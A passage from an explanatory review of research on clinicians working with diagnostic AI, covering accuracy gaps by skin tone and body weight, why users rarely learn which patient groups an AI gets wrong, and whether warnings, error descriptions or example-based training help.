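The assumption of independence may be wrong. On dark skin, for example, the AI may have been right mainly about typical cases that doctors had already recognised, which would leave it less to add. But this could explain only part of the difference. Primary-care physicians listed the correct disease on only about 14% of images of dark skin, and the AI was right on 58%, so it must have offered them a new correct diagnosis on at least 44%. If the physicians had ranked these new diagnoses first as often as the table implies they did for light skin, they would have gained about ten points instead of six.

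These doctors therefore probably rejected correct suggestions more often on dark skin. This is an inference from averages, because the main article gives acceptance rates only for all skin tones combined.

Groh and colleagues suggest that primary-care physicians know less about which diseases they can rule out on dark skin. This doesn't fully explain the result, because doctors who can't rule out a disease should be more willing to add it to their list. More likely, they wrongly rule diseases out. A doctor who expects a Lyme rash to be red may reject a correct suggestion of Lyme disease when the rash is brown or purple. Dermatologists are more likely to know that the rash can look either way, which would explain why their gap did not clearly widen.

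The doctors' backgrounds are consistent with this. Two thirds of primary-care physicians said they had not had enough training in diagnosing patients with darker skin, compared with one third of dermatologists. Primary-care physicians who saw mostly or only white patients were seven points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin when working alone. But neither finding directly shows how the doctors responded to the AI.

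### Why teams need testing by patient group

In this experiment, a team's accuracy for each group of patients depends on more than the AI's accuracy:

team accuracy = doctor's accuracy alone + (new correct suggestions × share accepted) − correct answers lost to wrong suggestions.

An AI can be equally accurate for two groups while the other quantities still differ. A developer who tested Groh's AI alone would have found no disadvantage for patients with dark skin, and testing it with dermatologists might not have revealed one either. The disadvantage appeared only among primary-care physicians, who need the most help with skin disease. Hospitals therefore need to measure team accuracy by patient group, with the kind of clinician who will use the AI.

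They should also look at referrals and biopsies. Primary-care physicians said they would refer patients with dark skin to a dermatologist 4.4 percentage points more often than those with light skin, which might correct some of their mistakes. But both dermatologists and primary-care physicians were less likely to order a biopsy for cutaneous T-cell lymphoma when the patient had dark skin, and a missed biopsy could delay treatment of a life-threatening cancer.

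#### When the AI is also unequal

Many skin-disease AIs are less accurate on dark skin. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a meta-analysis of 18 studies, found that accuracy tended to be higher on Fitzpatrick types 1 to 3 than on the darker types 4 to 6. *Performance Evaluation of ChatGPT-4o in Dermatological Diagnoses Across Fitzpatrick Skin Types* (Housley, Samia and Motaparthi, 2025) tested the model on 324 images with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses and found that it was significantly less accurate at identifying melanoma on types 3 to 6 than on types 1 and 2.

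An AI that performs worse on dark skin may also be less useful to doctors who treat patients with dark skin. In *Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases in Clinical Dermatology* (2025), a dermatologist rated the output of SkinGPT-4, a language model for skin disease. The ratings for the lightest and darkest skin differed by 0.10 for accuracy and 0.11 for usefulness to physicians. None of the three studies tested doctors using the AI, so they can't show how much of the inequality would carry over to a team's decisions.

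By a rough estimate from Groh's figures, if the real AI had been right on 48% of images of dark skin instead of 58%, and primary-care physicians had accepted its correct suggestions at the same rate, their gain on dark skin would have fallen by about one point. If the AI's accuracy had stayed the same but they had accepted its correct suggestions as often as they did on light skin, their gain would have roughly doubled. For these doctors, how often they accepted correct suggestions mattered more than a ten-point difference in the AI's accuracy would have. This wouldn't apply where clinicians readily follow wrong advice, as Jabbour's hospital clinicians did with a biased AI.

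An earlier Google study, *Race- and Ethnicity-Stratified Analysis of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Tool* (2022), measured teams using an AI whose accuracy differed slightly between patient groups. Way, Gupta and colleagues asked 20 primary-care physicians and 20 nurse practitioners to diagnose 1,047 past cases, and counted a diagnosis as correct if it agreed with a panel of dermatologists. The AI alone was right on 67% of cases among Black patients and among white patients, and on 59% to 62% in the other groups.

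| | Alone | With AI | Range of gains across groups | Best group's lead over worst, alone | Best group's lead over worst, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary-care physicians | 48% | 58% | 8 to 12 points | 5.3 points | 6.6 points |
| Nurse practitioners | 46% | 58% | 8 to 15 points | 5.2 points | 6.0 points |

Every group benefited from the AI, and the differences between groups barely changed. Clinicians were most accurate for Black patients both with and without the AI, but these differences could be due to chance. Way and colleagues grouped patients by self-reported race or ethnicity, which is a poor guide to skin tone, so their result doesn't contradict Groh's. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, an October 2026 review of skin imaging, warns against using broad racial categories in place of pigmentation.

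### Whether later studies agree

Few studies have measured doctors' accuracy with AI by skin tone. Ding, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy in dermatology across skin tones*, searched two large medical databases in June 2026 and found 16 studies that compared doctors' or medical students' accuracy on light and dark skin. Only one of these, Groh's, tested the effect of AI. Accuracy was lower on dark skin in 11 of the 16 studies, higher in three and not significantly different in two.

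The best later comparison is *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), since published in *Nature Medicine*. The researchers gave 153 primary-care physicians 12 images each, half of light skin and half of dark. Most images showed one of four diseases that earlier research had found harder for doctors to diagnose on dark skin. The researchers trained their AI to reduce differences between skin tones and chose images so that it would be right about 79% of the time.

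The physicians' leading diagnoses were right on 11.5% of images without AI and about 33% with it. The accuracy gap between light and dark skin was 4.6 points without AI and 2.9 points with it. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that the AI reduced disparities, and Xu's group concludes the same, but the change in the physicians' gap was far from statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from a narrowing of about nine points to a widening of about five, as Groh found.

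Xu and colleagues also tested 623 members of the public, who had to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Their accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% with AI, and the gap between skin tones fell from 3.3 percentage points to 1.7. Again, the change in the gap was not statistically significant.

The AI's overall accuracy may explain why the two experiments had conflicting results. Xu's group, which includes Groh, says that in the 2024 experiment the gap among primary-care physicians grew with the AI that was 47% accurate but shrank with the one that was 84% accurate. They suggest that doctors may adopt more wrong answers from a less accurate AI, especially on dark skin. Those wrong answers are unlikely to be the main reason, though, because wrong suggestions did little harm to leading diagnoses in Groh's experiment.

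Doctors may instead accept correct advice more readily from a more accurate AI. On 236 images, both of Groh's versions gave the same answer, so the only difference was the doctors' experience with the AI on other images. Primary-care physicians changed their diagnoses 61% of the time with the enhanced version and 54% with the real one. If doctors trust an accurate AI enough to accept suggestions that look wrong to them, their limited knowledge of dark skin will matter less, but neither experiment tested this directly.

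In every study, AI raised average accuracy for each patient group measured, but the results don't settle whether it widens or narrows the accuracy gaps between groups. Larger studies could settle this. One with a design like Xu's would need about 600 primary-care physicians, four times as many as took part in Xu's, for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change in the gap.

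## Why users rarely learn which patient groups an AI gets wrong

Researchers who compare an AI's accuracy on light and dark skin know the correct diagnosis for every photograph. A clinician who uses the AI at work has to discover such differences from a limited number of patients, and often never learns their correct diagnoses.

Experiments show that people learn less about an AI when they get no feedback, when the pattern of its errors has many exceptions, and when an update changes which cases it gets wrong. The evidence for other obstacles, such as small patient groups and selective checking of outcomes, comes from arithmetic and from what clinicians report about their work.

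### Too few patients

The groups for which an AI is unreliable may be small, and the disease it looks for may be rare within them. Slivnick, Hawkes and colleagues (2025), in *Cardiac amyloidosis detection from a single echocardiographic video clip*, tested an AI that uses a short ultrasound video of the heart to look for cardiac amyloidosis, a buildup of abnormal proteins in the heart muscle. Of the 2,719 patients, who came from 18 sites, 597 had the disease. The AI was too uncertain to classify 13% of the patients. Among the rest, it found 85% of those with the disease and correctly cleared 93% of those without it.

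Its sensitivity was lower in heavier patients, as measured by body mass index (BMI):

| BMI | Patients with the disease (approximate) | Sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18.5 to 25 | 147 | 90.5% | 85.5% to 94.9% |
| 25 to 30 | 141 | 86.4% | 79.4% to 92.0% |
| 30 to 35 | 52 | 71.6% | 52.8% to 82.4% |
| Above 35 | 25 | 61.1% | 40.5% to 85.7% |

The figure for the heaviest patients comes from about 25 people, and the AI missed about 10 of them. Its interval just overlaps with that for patients with a BMI of 18.5 to 25. Judging by the two intervals, the true gap could be anywhere from about 5 to 50 percentage points. The steady decline across the four groups makes chance a less likely explanation. But the researchers also divided patients by nine other features, and with that many comparisons some differences will arise by chance. So even a study of this size barely establishes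 the gap, and Slivnick's group describe the AI's performance as consistent across a range of patient characteristics.

A single cardiologist would take far longer to collect the same evidence. In a separate set of patients, chosen to resemble a screening population, 1.2% had amyloidosis. In the main test, about 15% of patients had a BMI above 35. At those rates, a cardiologist who used the AI on 1,000 patients a year would see about two a year with both. The AI would miss less than one of them a year on average, and the cardiologist would need about 13 years to see 25 such patients. It could easily take longer, because amyloidosis was less common among the heavier patients in the test.

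### Outcomes that never reach the clinician

A larger group can still provide too little evidence if the clinician seldom finds out whether the AI was right. Suppose a clinician uses an AI on 1,000 patients, and 50 of them belong to a group for which it errs 30% of the time instead of its usual 10%. The evidence then depends heavily on how many outcomes the clinician learns:

| | Clinician learns a fifth of outcomes | Clinician learns every outcome |
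|---|---|---|
| Patients in the group with a known outcome | 10 | 50 |
| Errors the clinician would see, on average | 3 | 15 |
| Errors expected at the usual 10% rate | 1 | 5 |
| Chance of seeing at least 3 (or 15) errors at the usual rate | 7% | Under 0.01% |

Anyone who kept count would clearly see a problem after 15 errors in 50 cases. Three errors in ten cases might make a careful clinician suspicious, but an AI that was no worse in this group than in others would make at least that many 7% of the time. And even with a true error rate of 30%, there is a 38% chance that the clinician would see two errors or fewer in ten cases.

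The one-fifth figure is an assumption, and the real share of outcomes that clinicians learn must vary widely between specialties. *A Patient Outcomes–Driven Feedback Platform for Emergency Medicine Clinicians* reports observations in two emergency departments and interviews with 11 clinicians, who said that they usually could not find out what happened to patients who had left. Some kept handwritten lists of patients to look up later or exchanged contact details with them, but only when they had time. In *Pneumonia diagnosis performance in the emergency department*, clinicians also described looking up the records of patients they were curious or worried about, and one said that they often got no feedback unless the patient came back.

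### How selective checking misleads

The outcomes clinicians do learn may be unrepresentative. Doctors confirm cardiac amyloidosis with further scans or a biopsy, which they order when they suspect the disease. If an AI misses the disease and the doctor stops suspecting it, nobody orders these tests and the mistake stays hidden.

Slivnick's figures show how this could mislead a doctor. The approximate counts below come from the published rates:

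| | BMI 18.5 to 25 | BMI above 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 565 | 307 |
| Disease found | 133 | 15 |
| Disease missed | 14 | 10 |
| False alarms | 36 | 12 |
| Share of the AI's alarms that were false | 21% | 44% |
| Share of the AI's all-clears that were wrong | 3.6% | 3.2% |
| All patients classified correctly | 91% | 93% |

The AI raised false alarms for only 4% of the heaviest patients without amyloidosis, compared with 8.5% in the lighter group. But because fewer of the heaviest patients had the disease, the share of alarms that were false was twice as high among them. A doctor who tested only the patients the AI flagged would see this higher share and might conclude that the AI flags the heaviest patients too readily. The doctor would learn to doubt its alarms in this group, although doubting its negative results mattered more because the AI's main weakness there was missing disease.

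Testing everyone would not be enough to correct this impression. The AI's all-clears were wrong about equally often in both groups, and it classified slightly more of the heaviest patients correctly overall. A doctor who only counted its mistakes would therefore see no problem. The gap appears only when someone compares the share of patients with the disease that the AI missed in each group.

Slivnick and colleagues could do this because they started with patients who already had a diagnosis. But they acknowledge that they did not test all the comparison patients for amyloidosis. They excluded anyone whose records later showed the disease, but some of the patients the AI seemed to clear correctly or flag wrongly may still have had it.

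Emergency departments may have the opposite problem. Clinicians there said that when they did hear about outcomes, the news was mostly bad. A doctor who hears mainly about patients who come back sicker could learn about an AI's missed diagnoses, but not about patients who took antibiotics for a pneumonia they never had. This feedback is clearly incomplete, but how much it distorts doctors' beliefs about an AI is still a matter of inference.

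### What people learn from feedback

The effect of having no feedback at all is better established. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students answer questions about science, logic and probability and then get advice on five of them from a language model. In one experiment with 420 students, the researchers made the model argue for either the right answer or the wrong answer on all of the first four questions. On the fifth, it always argued against an answer the student had got right and was very sure of. They randomly chose which students learned the correct answer after each question.

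Some students saw only a one-line recommendation. Among those who had a conversation with the model, the shares who gave up their correct answer to the fifth question were:

| | Model had been right four times | Model had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students received feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Students received no feedback | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, a bad record made students less likely to follow the model's last piece of bad advice, and a good record made them more likely to follow it. Without feedback, the model's record made no clear difference, since the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. The one-line recommendations, which are closer to what many medical AIs produce, were less persuasive but showed the same pattern. With feedback, 25% of students followed a recommendation from a model with a good record, and 6% followed one from a model with a bad record.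 Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%.

These students only had to learn whether the model was always right or always wrong, and even that was hard when they knew little about the question. In an earlier experiment, some students saw the model make four mistakes in a row and got feedback each time. On the last question, which was one they had been unsure about, they still adopted the model's answer 61% of the time.

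*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found no overall learning when people received an AI's recommendations without explicit feedback. (DGP stands for "data-generating process", here the unknown way the AI arrives at its advice.) The experiment had no comparison group that received feedback, so it cannot show that the lack of feedback was the reason.

People may also make little use of the feedback they get. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people worked with an AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each of 30 trials, participants saw whether the AI had been right and then rated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67% of trials, the rating did not change. It was more likely to change when the result was surprising.

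An unchanged rating doesn't prove that someone learned nothing. Biswas and colleagues point out that people may have rounded their answers, lost interest or changed their minds too slightly to report it. Excluding trials without a change, ratings moved on average about as far as they should under a standard statistical rule. If clinicians behave similarly, some would learn less from ten known outcomes than is mathematically possible.

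Learning how often an AI errs is also easier than learning where it errs. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) compared people who saw an AI fail on easy tasks with people who saw it fail on hard ones. People used the AI less after seeing more errors, but whether the errors fell on easy or hard tasks made no significant difference to their use. It did affect how well they expected the AI to perform, so they seem to have noticed the difference without acting on it. The nonsignificant result doesn't rule out an effect, and task difficulty is not a patient group, but this study is closer to the clinician's problem than experiments on overall reliability are.

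People can learn where an AI errs when only one cue matters and they can always see it. Participants in *Learning to Trust* predicted whether an AI was right from its stated confidence alone. Some were given an AI that was wrong more often when it was more confident, and even they improved over time. But the participants knew which cue to watch, whereas a clinician has to work out whether the AI's errors vary with age, weight, sex or something else.

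### Whether feedback makes teams better

If feedback teaches people when to trust an AI, it should bring teams closer to complementary performance. Berger, Burton and colleagues looked for this effect in the 74 papers that Vaccaro's group pooled (*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, 2025). Only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers during the main task. The typical experiment had a single session with 30 cases and no practice.

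The figures below compare the team with its better member on the same scale, Hedges' *g*, that Vaccaro's group used. Each range is where Berger's model puts the true value with 95% probability:

| | No feedback | Feedback | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | 0.34 (−0.01 to 0.69) |
| Studies with AI explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | 0.60 (0.00 to 0.94) |

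Only the team score for explanations without feedback clearly differs from zero. In studies without explanations, Berger and colleagues found no evidence that feedback mattered.

They suggest that explanations draw people's attention to the relevant features of a case, while feedback lets people check whether the AI's reasoning can be trusted. This is plausible, but none of the 74 papers varied feedback within an experiment. Comparing separate studies can't establish it, because the studies with feedback may have differed from the others in ways that also affect team performance.

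At least 36 of the 98 comparisons with feedback came from one experiment, in which Bansal's group asked people to judge reviews and answer law-school questions. The AI and the participants in that experiment were closely matched in accuracy, so the apparent benefit of feedback may come from that match instead.

A higher team score is also not direct evidence of learning. Only three of the ten papers reported how people's use of the AI changed from case to case. Berger and colleagues examined three published datasets that show such changes, and report detecting learning. But all the experiments took place in laboratories or online, and in a session of 30 cases, a patient group that made up 5% of cases would appear once or twice. The title of a later version of the paper more cautiously calls human learning "an understudied but promising lever".

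To show that feedback helps clinicians learn which patient groups an AI gets wrong, researchers would have to assign feedback at random, as Jones and colleagues did, and then measure how much clinicians rely on the AI for each group.

### Too many possible groups

A clinician who knows that an AI makes mistakes still has to work out what the affected patients have in common. Ten yes-or-no features, such as whether the patient is over 65 or has diabetes, can be combined in pairs to define 180 groups. If the clinician knew ten outcomes in each group, and the AI erred at its usual 10% rate in all of them, about 13 groups would still show three or more errors by chance.

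Now suppose that the AI errs 30% of the time in exactly one of the groups, and the clinician has no idea which. Before seeing any outcomes, the chance that a particular group is the affected one is 1 in 180, or 0.6%. Exactly three errors in ten cases are

(0.3 / 0.1)³ × (0.7 / 0.9)⁷ ≈ 4.6

times as likely in the affected group as in an ordinary one. Seeing them raises the chance that this is the affected group from 0.6% to only 2.5%. Fifteen errors in 50 cases would raise it to 92%. The same share of errors can therefore mean almost nothing or almost settle the matter, depending on how many outcomes the clinician knows.

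Medical knowledge can shorten the search. A cardiologist who knows that ultrasound images are often less clear in heavy patients might suspect that an AI would do worse on them. If a clinician considered only five groups, all equally plausible, and the affected group was among them, three errors in ten cases would raise that group's probability from 20% to 54%. Medical knowledge helps only if it leads the clinician to consider the right group. Few clinicians would think to check, for example, for a bias that depended on how a hospital's software processes its images.

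Overlapping patient features make the AI's error patterns harder to learn. Slivnick's AI also found only 60% of cases in patients whose heart's dividing wall was 10 to 12 millimetres thick, compared with 92% in those whose wall was thicker than 16. If the AI missed the disease in a heavy patient with a fairly thin wall, a doctor couldn't tell from that case whether weight or wall thickness was responsible.

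The numbers of possible groups come from arithmetic, but Bansal's game provides some experimental support, since players generally scored lower when they could see more features. The game had far fewer features than an ordinary medical record.

### Errors that follow no clean rule

The AI in the example is also right about most patients in the affected group and wrong about some patients outside it. Players of Bansal's game barely improved when Marvin had exceptions of both kinds, and the contrast they had to detect was much stronger:

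| | Game with two-sided errors | Example of 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate inside the group | 85% | 30% |
| Error rate outside it | 15% | 10% |
| How much likelier an error is inside the group | 5.7 times | 3 times |
| How much likelier a correct answer is outside it | 5.7 times | 1.3 times |

A correct recommendation was as informative as a wrong one in the game, but in the example it gives the clinician very little information, because the AI is usually right about both kinds of patient. Measured on a logarithmic scale, so that evidence from successive cases can be added up, each patient in the affected group provides on average about one eighth as much evidence as each object that fit the rule in the game. Most of the AI's mistakes would also draw the clinician's attention away from the group, because only 15 of its 110 errors on the 1,000 patients would be on patients in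 the group.

Clinicians have medical knowledge and more reason to look for the pattern, so they might do better than the players. But they would have to find a weaker pattern with slower and less complete feedback.

#### Features the user cannot see

An AI's errors can also look random when they depend on something the user doesn't know. This is an inference, because the errors in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues always depended on features that players could see.

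The effect could be large. Suppose the AI errs on 30% of scans made with a certain machine setting and 10% of the rest. If 5% of patients in every age group, sex and weight class have scans with that setting, the AI's error rate is 11% in each group. A clinician who doesn't know the setting would find no unusual error rate in any of these groups, however many outcomes became available. An engineer with the settings on file could find the pattern by comparing error rates across settings.

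#### Software that changes too soon

The AI may change before clinicians can collect enough evidence about its errors. In the example, a clinician who learns a fifth of outcomes gets ten useful outcomes for every 1,000 patients, and so would need 5,000 patients to get 50. If the developer updates the AI after 2,000 patients, the clinician has only 20 useful outcomes from the old version, and these may not apply to the new one.

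If an update corrects the AI's errors in a patient group, a clinician who had learned to distrust its advice for those patients will now reject good advice. New errors elsewhere can also make the team perform worse, as they did in the Marvin experiments. Players in those experiments received feedback after every decision, so they could relearn when the AI errs faster than most clinicians could.

### Noticing a bias and still absorbing it

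Noticing that something is wrong with an AI may not be enough to use it well. In a study of cold, influenza and dengue diagnoses, von Felten and colleagues gave participants two AIs. They trained one on equal numbers of cases of each disease and the other on data with 95% of the cold and influenza cases removed. This class imbalance, in which some outcomes are much rarer than others in the training data, made the second AI diagnose dengue too often.

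Each participant judged 60 patients with each AI. The researchers chose the cases so that both AIs were right exactly half the time. Participants apparently never learned the true diagnoses. They responded to the two AIs very differently:

| | Balanced AI | Imbalanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they had been wrong | 55% | 12% |
| Kept their own answer when it was right and the AI was wrong | 58% | 75% |

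With the imbalanced AI, participants rejected more of the bad advice but also most of the good advice. Von Felten's group suggest that participants detected the bias and then stopped relying on the AI, even where it was right.

The low figure of 12% may partly reflect a mismatch between what participants knew about dengue and how common it was in the experiment. The researchers had told them that dengue was very rare in Europe. But because the AI mostly diagnosed dengue, much of its correct advice probably concerned patients who had it. Participants who believed what they were told had good reason to reject that advice.

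The study also looked at base-rate neglect, the tendency to give too little weight to how common a disease is. Participants became more likely to diagnose dengue as they worked with the imbalanced AI, even in the first answers they gave before seeing its advice on that patient, but less likely as they worked with the balanced AI. So people who rejected most of the imbalanced AI's useful advice still came to diagnose the disease it over-diagnosed more often.

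The researchers decided to analyse changes over time only after registering their plans, so this finding needs confirmation. It also comes from people without medical training, using AIs far less accurate than a hospital would accept. If it holds for clinicians, it adds another obstacle to learning where an AI fails. Clinicians who get no independent feedback may gradually come to judge an AI by expectations it has shaped, which would make its mistakes harder to recognise.

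### A bias that laboratory staff noticed

Users sometimes find out which patients an AI gets wrong. Nouis, Uren and Jariwala (2025), in *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, interviewed 40 clinicians, administrators and developers at a National Health Service trust in the English West Midlands. One biomedical scientist said staff had discovered an AI "under-reading certain cell abnormalities in minority populations" and had to double-check everything.

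The scientist's account is brief, but laboratory work plausibly removes several of the obstacles. When an AI classifies cells, a trained person can usually check the same cells for anything it missed. This takes minutes and doesn't depend on whether the patient comes back. Another scientist in the study, who used a system that classifies blood cells, described investigating by hand when it flagged an odd pattern without explanation.

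Staff can also discover under-reading by checking samples in which the AI found nothing. This takes a second look at a sample the laboratory already has, whereas the equivalent check for cardiac amyloidosis would mean a further scan or a biopsy for patients whom nobody suspects of having the disease. Half of the 40 participants said that staff must review AI recommendations, and 14 mentioned manual review of the AI's output for certain patients.

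The pattern may also have been easier to spot because the AI erred in one direction, on particular abnormalities, in patients who shared a feature people already associate with biased AI. If staff suspected ethnicity from the start, they had far fewer than 180 groups to consider.

Staff at the trust also reported that voice-operated triage tools, which help decide how urgently patients need care, flagged too few patients with strong regional accents. Here again, a person can check the AI's output directly by listening to what the patient said on the call.

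Laboratories may have a further advantage if several people see the AI's results and share what they find. In the example of 1,000 patients, one clinician knew ten outcomes from the affected group. Five such clinicians would together know 50, enough to make the problem unmistakable if somebody combined their records. One administrator at the trust said that staff log every AI recommendation and whether anyone overrides it, and investigate any consistent errors they see.

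A log of this kind records disagreements between clinicians and the AI, but not who was right. Combining records also can't recover outcomes that nobody checked. If all five clinicians stop testing for a disease whenever the AI finds nothing, their combined records will contain five times as many false alarms but still none of the missed cases.

The laboratory example is one person's recollection, without error rates or an independent check that the bias was real. Nouis and colleagues invited 58 people, and the 40 who agreed to take part may have had stronger views about AI than the rest. In response to the suspected bias, the staff went back to checking everything, which protects patients but loses much of the time the AI was supposed to save. To save that time safely, they would have needed to know which patients they could still rely on the AI for.

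## Telling users where an AI fails

A developer who has tested an AI on thousands of patients may already know which ones it gets wrong. The developer could then describe the error boundary to clinicians, so they wouldn't have to discover it themselves.

The benefit of telling clinicians about an AI's errors depends on which recommendations they then override. In the earlier worked example, the AI was more accurate than the clinician on group A but less accurate on the smaller group B. If a message makes the clinician override a fifth of recommendations in both groups, accuracy falls from the AI's 90% to 89%. If it makes the clinician override a fifth in group B alone, accuracy rises to 90.6%. A warning that the AI makes mistakes could easily lead to overrides in both groups, while a description of group B is meant to limit them to that group.

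### General warnings

People can follow an AI's consistent mistakes even when those mistakes are visible. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked students and online volunteers to classify pictures of tissue made up of dark and light cells. Participants learned a simple rule, for example that a sample with more dark cells than light ones was positive for an invented disease. A simulated AI gave good advice except on samples with 40% dark cells, which it always got wrong. The error was visible in the picture, and people working without the AI misclassified only about 6% of these samples.

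In the second of three experiments, people who received the AI's advice misclassified 35% of these samples. When the researchers switched the AI off, the same people still got 18% wrong, compared with 5% for those who had never used it. They also tended to follow the AI's bias on samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, even though the AI had never classified such samples for them.

Practising without the AI first did not protect people from its errors. In the third experiment, people who began without the AI misclassified 7% of the critical samples on their own and 37% once they had its advice. About 81% of participants in that experiment said they had noticed errors in the AI's recommendations, which means many people copied the AI despite noticing that it was unreliable.

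In a follow-up, Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested whether a warning would reduce the copying. Before starting, some participants read that AI systems are not infallible and can be biased. The researchers ran this test twice, the second time with an extra group that never used the AI. These are the shares of the critical samples that people misclassified:

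| | Warned | Not warned | Never used the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test (198 people), with the AI | 17% | 30% | |
| First test, after losing the AI | 14% | 28% | |
| Second test (243 people), with the AI | 32% | 35% | 4% |
| Second test, after losing the AI | 15% | 24% | 6% |

In the first test, the warning roughly halved the errors. Afterwards, 93% of warned participants reported noticing AI mistakes, compared with 81.6% of the others. In the second test, the differences between warned and unwarned participants could be due to chance, both while they used the AI and after they lost access to it.

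In the second test, warned and unwarned participants did not differ significantly after losing the AI, and this is the comparison that tests the warning. Vicente and Matute still conclude that the warning reduced later copying, because unwarned participants did significantly worse than people who had never used the AI, while warned participants did not. Together, the two tests suggest that a general warning helps somewhat, but that nobody should depend on it while the AI is giving advice.

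In another of their experiments, students who read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong misclassified 13% of the critical samples while using it, compared with 20% for those who read that 80% were correct and 29% for those who received no information. Vicente and Matute recommend emphasising the error rate over the accuracy, but the difference between those two wordings was not statistically clear. The students who received no information made the best estimate of the AI's error rate (22%, against a true figure of 17%) but copied its mistakes most, so knowing how often it erred evidently did not help them recognise its errors.

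The warnings also helped partly because participants could check every sample by eye, which doctors often can't do. Greater care therefore corrected mistakes without making participants reject good advice. A doctor who can't tell which recommendations are wrong can only become more sceptical of all of them. General training in AI has the same limitation, and the trained physicians in Qazi's trial still followed bad advice.

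### Naming the weak groups

A more specific message identifies which cases to doubt. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested such messages with 225 online workers, who judged hotel reviews, satellite images or photographs of birds.

Each worker judged 30 items. The simulated AI was right on 95% of the 20 ordinary items, 40% of the five items in one weak group, and 20% of the five in another. For hotel reviews, the weak groups were very short reviews and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. A third of the workers had no AI, a third saw its answers, and a third saw its answers along with a line of text whenever an item belonged to a weak group. The line gave the AI's accuracy on that kind of item, so these workers didn't have to remember or recognise the groups.

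Workers with the descriptions were about 14 percentage points more accurate on reviews and 8 points more accurate on birds than people working alone. On satellite images, where people were already about 90% accurate, the two groups did not clearly differ. The more important comparison is with workers who saw the AI's answers without descriptions. Compared with that group, the descriptions did not significantly improve overall accuracy on any of the three tasks, though with only about 25 people in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. Complementary performance occurred only on birds, as described earlier.

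The clearest success involved two woodpecker species that the AI often confused. Workers who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these birds than workers without AI, while those who also saw the description did not. People could tell the two species apart themselves, so they only needed a reason to rely on their own judgment.

On hotel reviews, the descriptions did not improve accuracy in either weak group, although simply reversing the AI's answers there would have. A review is either real or fake, so if the AI is right 20% of the time, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. A worker who reversed the AI's answers in both weak groups and accepted all the others would have got 26 of 30 right, or 87%. Workers with the descriptions scored about 69%.

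Cabrera and colleagues suggest that these workers knew the AI was probably wrong but did not know whether to override it. Doctors could have more trouble, because rejecting one diagnosis often leaves many others. Cabrera and colleagues therefore advise that descriptions help the user decide what to do instead. They also advise keeping descriptions short and limiting them to common or serious errors, since people start to ignore frequent alerts.

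Naming the groups where the AI is weak may also reduce unnecessary overrides on ordinary cases. Workers given descriptions of these groups seemed to accept more of the AI's answers on ordinary items than workers without them, perhaps because its errors now looked confined to a few known types. The difference was not statistically clear, so the evidence is weak. A real effect would be valuable, because unnecessary overrides on ordinary cases can easily cancel what a team gains in a small weak group.

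### Teaching with examples and rules

Developers can also train people before they start using an AI. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) presents an algorithm that chooses the training examples, so nobody has to identify in advance the groups on which the AI performs poorly.

The algorithm starts with past cases whose right answers are known and determines whether the person or the AI is likely to do better on each. It then uses a mathematical representation of the cases to measure how similar they are. The researchers assume that people already have a habit of deferring to the AI in some cases and not others, and that each example they study changes this habit only for cases within a certain radius of similarity. The algorithm therefore selects the example and radius that would most reduce the team's errors, adds that example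 to the lesson, and repeats. In the strictest version, the same member of the team must be the better choice for every case within the radius.

If people learn exactly as assumed, this method achieves at least 63% of the improvement possible with the best set of examples of the same size. In a simulation of an image task, four examples raised the accuracy of ideal learners from 91.0% to 96.3%.

Real people learned less in an experiment that Mozannar and colleagues ran with 150 online workers. The workers answered questions about short passages with a simulated AI that was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. Fifty workers studied nine examples chosen by the algorithm. After each one, they saw the right answer, the AI's answer and which of the two to rely on. They also saw two contrasting cases that marked the limits of the region, then wrote their own rule about when to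 trust the AI. Another 50 studied examples chosen by an older method, and the other 50 had no training.

The researchers scored answers from 0 to 100 by how closely their wording matched the correct answer:

| | All questions | Questions people answered themselves | Questions they gave to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the algorithm's examples | 58.2 | 67.6 | 50.7 |
| No training | 57.6 | 57.6 | 57.8 |

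Training made no clear difference overall. But the untrained workers could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it, while the trained workers had to rely on what they had learned, so the comparison may hide some benefit of training. Both groups beat the AI alone, which scored 46.7, but the researchers did not measure people alone, so they could not test for complementary performance.

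Only half of the trained workers wrote accurate rules about the AI, such as that it was good at a particular topic. They scored 62.8, while the other half scored 53.5. The rules may not explain the whole gap, because careful workers may have both written better rules and answered more questions correctly. It is more worrying that half of the workers failed to learn where the AI made errors, even though the boundary was clean and they saw nine hand-picked examples with feedback. A medical AI's errors are unlikely to have such a clean boundary, which would make them harder to teach.

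The algorithm also works poorly without information about where the user is weak. In another simulation, users without training fell 16.7 percentage points short of always choosing the better member. Training reduced this gap to 6.4 points when the algorithm was given the user's accuracy on each kind of case, but only to 13.5 points when it wasn't. About two thirds of the benefit therefore depended on this information. Mozannar and colleagues did not have it when they chose examples for the online workers.

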